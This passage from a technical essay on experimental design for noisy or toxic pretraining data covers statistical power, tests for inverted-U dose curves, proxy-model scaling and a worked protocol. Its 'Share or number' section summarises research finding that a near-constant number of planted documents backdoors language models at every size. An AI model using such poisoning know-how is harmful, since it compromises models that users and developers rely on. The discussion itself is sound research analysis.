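n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² × s²/d².

Power is the chance that the test detects a real gain. For a 1-point gain and a standard deviation of 0.7, the formula gives 7.7, or about 8 seeds per dose. Estimating the standard deviation from the same runs raises this to about 9. Halving the gain to 0.5 points quadruples the original requirement, to 31 seeds.

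Few of the experiments in earlier sections had that many seeds. By the same formula, an experiment with three seeds per dose can reliably detect only gains of 1.6 points or more. The standard deviation between seeds can also be much larger than 0.7 points. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 1 billion parameters three times on each of 25 datasets. For some datasets, the standard deviation between runs was as high as 2 points of accuracy on most tasks. With a standard deviation of 2 points, reliably detecting a 1-point gain takes 63 seeds per dose.

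Extra seeds don't reduce errors that come from the test itself. If all the models answer the same 90 questions, and those questions happen to favour one dose, every seed repeats the same bias. Reducing that bias requires a larger test or a second set of questions.

### Why a fitted parabola can mislead

Researchers often look for an inverted U by fitting a parabola to the scores,

y = a + bp + cp²,

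where p is the dose. If c is significantly negative and the top of the parabola lies within the tested range, they report a peak. But a negative c shows only that the curve bends downwards, and a curve that rises steeply and then levels off bends downwards too.

The unsafe-image experiment is a good example. Its four models produced unsafe pictures 16.6%, 20.6%, 25.5% and 26.4% of the time, at doses of 0%, 1.21%, 5% and 9.6%. The least-squares parabola is

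unsafe rate = 17.0 + 2.60p − 0.170p²,

which peaks at a dose of about 7.6%, although the measured rate never falls. The fit looks good, since the parabola passes within 0.7 points of every measurement. Taken at face value, it means that raising the dose from 7.6% to 9.6% would make the generator slightly safer. Extended to 15.3%, it predicts the same unsafe rate as for a corpus with no unsafe pictures at all.

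Simonsohn (2025), in *Bending Over Backwards*, explains why this happens. A parabola can't rise and then stay level. If most of the data lie where the curve is steep, the best fit follows the steep part and has to turn down later, whatever the later data look like. The explanation was a response to a study of 188 employees, which had found that creativity peaked at moderate levels of AI use. About 38% of the employees were near the bottom of the scale for AI use, and fewer than 10% were near the top. When Simonsohn left out those at the bottom, the apparent decline at the top disappeared.

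Dose experiments are prone to the same error because researchers tend to place doses close together near zero, where a saturating curve is steepest.

### Better tests for an inverted U

Lind and Mehlum (2007), in *With or Without U?*, proposed a stricter test. The slope of the parabola at dose p is b + 2cp, and an inverted U has to rise at the lowest dose tested and fall at the highest:

b + 2c × (lowest dose) > 0 and b + 2c × (highest dose) < 0.

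The researcher tests each slope separately and accepts the inverted U only if both results are significant. Equivalently, the result is significant at 5% only if a 90% confidence interval for the position of the peak lies entirely within the tested range. This interval also shows how uncertain the best dose is.

Lind and Mehlum applied the test to data on income and inequality from 29 countries. The squared term was 2.89 standard errors from zero, but the downward slope at the highest incomes was only 1.85, so the evidence for a decline was much weaker than the squared term suggested, though still significant.

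The test guards against a fitted peak that is too close to the edge of the data to trust, but it still assumes that the true curve is a parabola. In the unsafe-image data, the fitted slope at 9.6% is −0.67. If the only error is sampling error from the 10,000 prompts given to each model, that slope is about three standard errors below zero, so the data pass the test even though the measured rate never falls. If the error is instead estimated from how badly the parabola fits, the data fail, because fitting three coefficients to four points leaves only one degree of freedom for the estimate. Kostyshak (2017), in *Non-Parametric Testing of U-Shaped Relationships*, makes the same general criticism, that the test inherits the parabola's weaknesses.

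*Two-lines* (Simonsohn, 2017) replaces the parabola with two straight lines, one fitted to the low values and one to the high values. The test supports an inverted U only if the first slope is significantly positive and the second is significantly negative. The lines needn't meet, and the true curve needn't be straight, because each line only estimates the average slope over its range.

The hard part is deciding where to split the data. Simonsohn's "Robin Hood" procedure fits a smooth curve, finds its highest interior point, and then moves the split to give more data to whichever line has the weaker evidence. In his simulations, this procedure detected real U shapes more often than the other ways of splitting the data. Fitting a parabola often indicated U shapes that didn't exist.

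The two-lines approach detects no peak in the unsafe-image data, because any split that leaves two doses on each side gives a second line that rises, from 25.5% to 26.4%.

Yair Heller found a case in which the test reported false U shapes about 20% of the time, because the data were noisier in one part of the range than in another. Simonsohn fixed this by using robust standard errors, which don't assume equal noise throughout. The fix matters for dose experiments because training can become less stable at high doses, which makes results vary more between seeds. The statistician Andrew Gelman welcomed the correction in his blog post *Post-publication review succeeds again! (Two-lines edition.)* (2017), but didn't accept the significance-testing framework behind the method. Dean Eckles commented on the post that Simonsohn had supported the test with simulations and informal arguments, but not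 a proof.

Both tests are also hard to use here because they were designed for surveys with hundreds of observations spread along a scale. A dose experiment may have only six doses, which leaves about three for each line, and a peak at 1% could have only one dose below it.

Unlike a survey researcher, someone who runs a training experiment can choose the doses and repeat them. The simplest test is to pick a promising dose, then train new models at that dose, at zero and at a high dose. If the promising dose beats both of the others, the curve must rise and then fall somewhere between zero and the high dose, whatever its exact shape. The doses should be well apart because, as Kostyshak points out, neighbouring groups near a turning point have nearly equal averages, so it takes a very large sample to tell them apart.

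### Share or number

A test can confirm that a peak exists but can't show whether it depends on the share of noisy examples or on their number. Friedrich and colleagues found that, for unsafe images, the share predicted harm much better than the number did.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found the reverse for documents that an attacker plants to create a backdoor. They pretrained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and increased the amount of text in proportion to model size, so the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. A near-constant number of planted documents affected all the models to a similar degree, even though those documents made up a far smaller share of the larger corpora. The number also mattered more than the share when the team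 fine-tuned a finished model.

The difference probably depends on whether the clean data influence the same responses as the noise. An image generator handles a request for a violent picture using what it learned from both violent and peaceful pictures, so adding peaceful pictures can dilute the effect of the violent ones. A backdoor responds to a cue that ordinary documents don't contain. Adding more of these documents gives the model no examples of the cue without the bad behaviour, so it does little to dilute the backdoor. Still, Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened one kind of backdoor.

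Whether harm depends on the share or the number of corrupted documents affects how far a threshold measured in one corpus applies to another. Suppose that harm begins in a corpus of 1 million documents when 0.1% of them, or 1,000, are corrupted. If harm depends on the share, a corpus of 100 million documents can contain 100,000 corrupted documents before harm begins. If it depends on the number, the limit is still 1,000 documents, or 0.001%.

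Any benefit from noisy examples could also depend on their number. If a model needs a certain amount of toxic text to learn what toxicity is, a larger corpus would contain that amount at a lower fraction, so the best fraction would fall as the corpus grew.

### A fair comparison

Suppose that a researcher has 20 billion tokens of clean text and wants to test a 10% dose of toxic forum posts. These four corpora would separate the effect of the toxicity from the effects of extra text and forum style:

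| Corpus | Clean text | Added or swapped text |
|---|---|---|
| Clean baseline | 20 billion | None |
| Addition | 20 billion | 2.2 billion toxic posts |
| Replacement | 18 billion | 2 billion toxic posts |
| Style control | 20 billion | 2.2 billion polite posts |

If the toxic posts help when they are added to the clean text but not when they replace some of it, they are useful only to someone who has run out of clean text. The polite posts provide the control that the 4chan experiment lacked. The researcher should also train one model on clean text alone, for as many steps as the model trained with added posts.

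Experiments should vary the intensity of corruption separately from the fraction of corrupted examples, because the best fraction can depend on intensity, as it does in linear regression. For toxic text, the researcher could test mildly rude posts, insults and violent threats at each fraction.

The researcher also needs to compare safety at equal loss, as with the steered models whose results peaked near 10% toxic text. This requires applying the safety treatment to every model at several strengths and recording safety and loss at each strength.

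### From small models to large ones

Training a very large model eight times for each fraction of noisy data is too expensive, so developers test data on small models and assume that the result will carry over. Magnusson and colleagues measured how often this works. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on the same 25 datasets. For each pair of datasets, they checked whether the one that produced the better small model also produced the better large one.

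Ranking datasets by the results of models with 150 million parameters identified the better dataset in about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The 25 datasets form 300 pairs, so about 60 choices were wrong. Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight methods that fit a trend through several model sizes and extrapolate it. None did better than ranking the datasets at one small model size with the same amount of compute.

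The 80% figure is probably optimistic for choosing a dose, because the 25 datasets differed in their sources, filtering and deduplication, while two neighbouring doses of the same noise may differ very little. Magnusson and colleagues also found that the trends for different datasets often crossed as models grew, though some of the crossings could be due to chance. A ranking at a single small size cannot predict these crossings.

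Small models fail nearly every question on a hard test, so their accuracy can't separate good data from bad, but the probability they give to the correct answer can still vary with the data. On two coding tests, replacing accuracy with this probability raised correct choices of the better data from near chance to about 80%, but the same change didn't help on two mathematics tests.

A proxy model can also be too small. In *Olmix* (2026), rankings of data mixtures from 30-million-parameter models had a correlation of about 0.90 with rankings from 1-billion-parameter models. For 1-million-parameter models, the correlation was 0.73, which the study considers unreliable. *Data Mixture Optimization* (2025) likewise found that small runs were more informative the closer they were in size to the target. It recommends testing mixtures at several increasing sizes and narrowing the choice at each one.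 Training settings also matter. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) reports that using a very low learning rate in the small runs made their results carry over much better.

### When the best mixture changes with scale

Scaling laws for data mixtures are formulas that predict a model's loss from its size, its amount of training and the share of each kind of data. Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, compared two of them. In the additive law,

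loss = E(h) + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where h is the list of shares, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Only the first term depends on the mixture, so the best mixture is the same at every scale. In the joint law, A and B also depend on h, so the best mixture can change as the model or the training run grows.

Both laws were fitted to language models with 412 million to 1.4 billion parameters and tested on models with 3 billion and 7 billion. Each percentage is the average error in the predicted loss.

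| Text | Additive law | Joint law |
|---|---|---|
| C4 web pages | 0.31% | 0.34% |
| Common Crawl | 0.58% | 0.90% |
| Books | 0.80% | 1.19% |
| GitHub code | 1.17% | 2.51% |
| arXiv papers | 2.09% | 1.62% |

These errors are small, and mixtures chosen with either law beat the alternatives that Shukor and colleagues tried. But the errors can still be too large for choosing a dose. At a loss of 2.6, an error of 0.8% is about 0.02, which equals the difference in loss before steering between the clean model and the 10% model in the toxic-text experiment. Shukor and colleagues also fitted the laws to mixtures in which every kind of data had a share of at least 10%, so a developer comparing doses of 0%, 1% and 5% would have to extrapolate.

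Whether the best dose moves with scale depends on how the noise affects the loss. For illustration, suppose that a dose p, written as a fraction, changes the loss by

−0.2p + p² + 0.2p × √(150 million/N).

The first two terms are a benefit that has an optimum at 10%. The last is a cost that shrinks as the model grows, perhaps because the noise uses up capacity that a small model can't spare. Setting the slope to zero gives

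best dose = 0.1 × (1 − √(150 million/N)).

The best dose of noise is 0% for a model with 150 million parameters, 5% for one with 600 million and 7.5% for one with 2.4 billion. A developer who tested only the smallest model would conclude that noise never helps. Without the last term, the best dose would be 10% at every size.

Dai and Zheng (2026), in *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, give a reason to expect harm of this kind. They treat each kind of data as a collection of skills, some common and some rare. Different kinds of data share most of the common skills, such as basic grammar, but have separate rare ones. A model with limited capacity learns the most frequent skills first, so the rare skills of one kind of data compete with those of another for the remaining capacity. Like the linear model of Mohri and colleagues, this account implies that junk text does less damage in a large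 model. That fits the finding that the best web filter becomes looser as computing power grows.

Dai and Zheng also found that the best mixture moves towards data that are harder to learn, because the skills those data teach need more examples. Formulas fitted to small models with their method predicted effective mixtures for larger ones.

The best dose can also fall with scale, as the regression formula for input noise and the entanglement argument for toxic text suggest. Cubuk and colleagues' warning about small proxy tasks therefore applies to noise in general. Without knowing why the noise helps, it is hard to predict even whether a proxy task will overestimate or underestimate the best dose.

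### A protocol, with numbers

The same steps, in order, would apply to almost any kind of noise. The example here is whether toxic forum posts help a language model that will later undergo safety training.

Before training anything, the researcher writes down a single outcome and the smallest gain worth having. Here the outcome is the percentage of toxic replies to 10,000 prompts after safety training, with all models compared at the same loss on ordinary text. The smallest worthwhile gain is 1 percentage point. Other outcomes can suggest new experiments, but they can't replace this one if it shows no benefit.

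Next comes an audit of the noise. Suppose that people read 400 of the supposedly toxic posts and judge 15% to be harmless, and that 1% of the supposedly clean text turns out to be toxic. A nominal dose of 10% is then really

0.10 × 85% + 0.90 × 1% = 9.4%,

and the nominal dose of zero is really 1%. An audit like this would have exposed the mathematics answers that earlier researchers wrongly believed were all incorrect.

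The researcher then tests a wide range of doses to bracket the optimum, such as 0%, 1%, 3%, 6%, 12% and 25%. Each corpus has the same clean text plus a different amount of toxic text. If the best result comes at 25%, the researcher also needs to test higher doses, and if it comes at 1%, lower ones such as 0.3%.

At this stage, three seeds per dose are enough, because the purpose is only to find a candidate and estimate the spread between seeds. With a standard deviation of 0.7 points, the standard error at each dose is 0.4, so about half a point of the best-scoring dose's lead over the zero dose is likely to be luck. The 18 runs together give a fair estimate of the standard deviation. If it is 1.0 instead of 0.7, the next stage would need 16 seeds per dose instead of 8.

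Suppose 6% looks best in the first stage. To confirm it, the researcher trains new models at 0%, 6% and 25%, and others with 6% polite forum posts, using 8 fresh seeds for each. The researcher then tests them on prompts that weren't used to choose the dose, preferably with a different toxicity classifier. The first-stage results are excluded because they were used to choose 6%.

With 8 seeds per dose, the 95% confidence interval for a difference between two doses is about ±0.75 points. If the 6% models produce 1.2 points fewer toxic replies than the clean ones, the interval runs from 0.45 to 1.95, and the benefit is probably real. If the difference is 0.3 points, the interval runs from −0.45 to 1.05, which doesn't rule out a useful gain. To show an interior optimum, the 6% models must also produce fewer toxic replies than the 25% models. To attribute the benefit to the toxicity itself, they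 must produce fewer than the models with polite posts as well.

The researcher repeats both stages with a larger model and tests all six doses again in case the optimum has moved. The table assumes 20 tokens of clean text per parameter and the same 6% candidate at the larger size.

| Stage | Parameters | Corpora | Seeds each | Runs | Computing cost (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket | 150 million | 6 | 3 | 18 | 5 × 10¹⁹ |
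| Confirm | 150 million | 4 | 8 | 32 | 1 × 10²⁰ |
| Bracket | 1 billion | 6 | 3 | 18 | 2.4 × 10²¹ |
| Confirm | 1 billion | 4 | 8 | 32 | 4.3 × 10²¹ |

The 50 small runs together use little more compute than a single run of the larger model, so there is no good reason to use fewer seeds at the small size. The larger runs account for nearly all of the total compute. A researcher without enough compute for them could leave out the polite posts at that size, or accept that the experiment can detect only a bigger gain.

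This design may also suggest whether the share or the number of toxic tokens matters. A 6% dose for the small model is about 190 million toxic tokens, which would be about 1% of the larger corpus. If the best dose stays at 6%, the share is probably what matters. If it falls to about 1%, the number may matter instead, although a larger model might also need less toxic text. Training the small model on the larger corpus would help distinguish these two explanations.

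The researcher gives every model the same safety training at several strengths, and measures toxicity before this training, after it, and again after fine-tuning the model on harmless material such as school mathematics. A company that keeps its model on its own computers can choose the fraction of corrupted examples using the toxicity measured after safety training, while one that publishes the weights should use the toxicity measured after fine-tuning.
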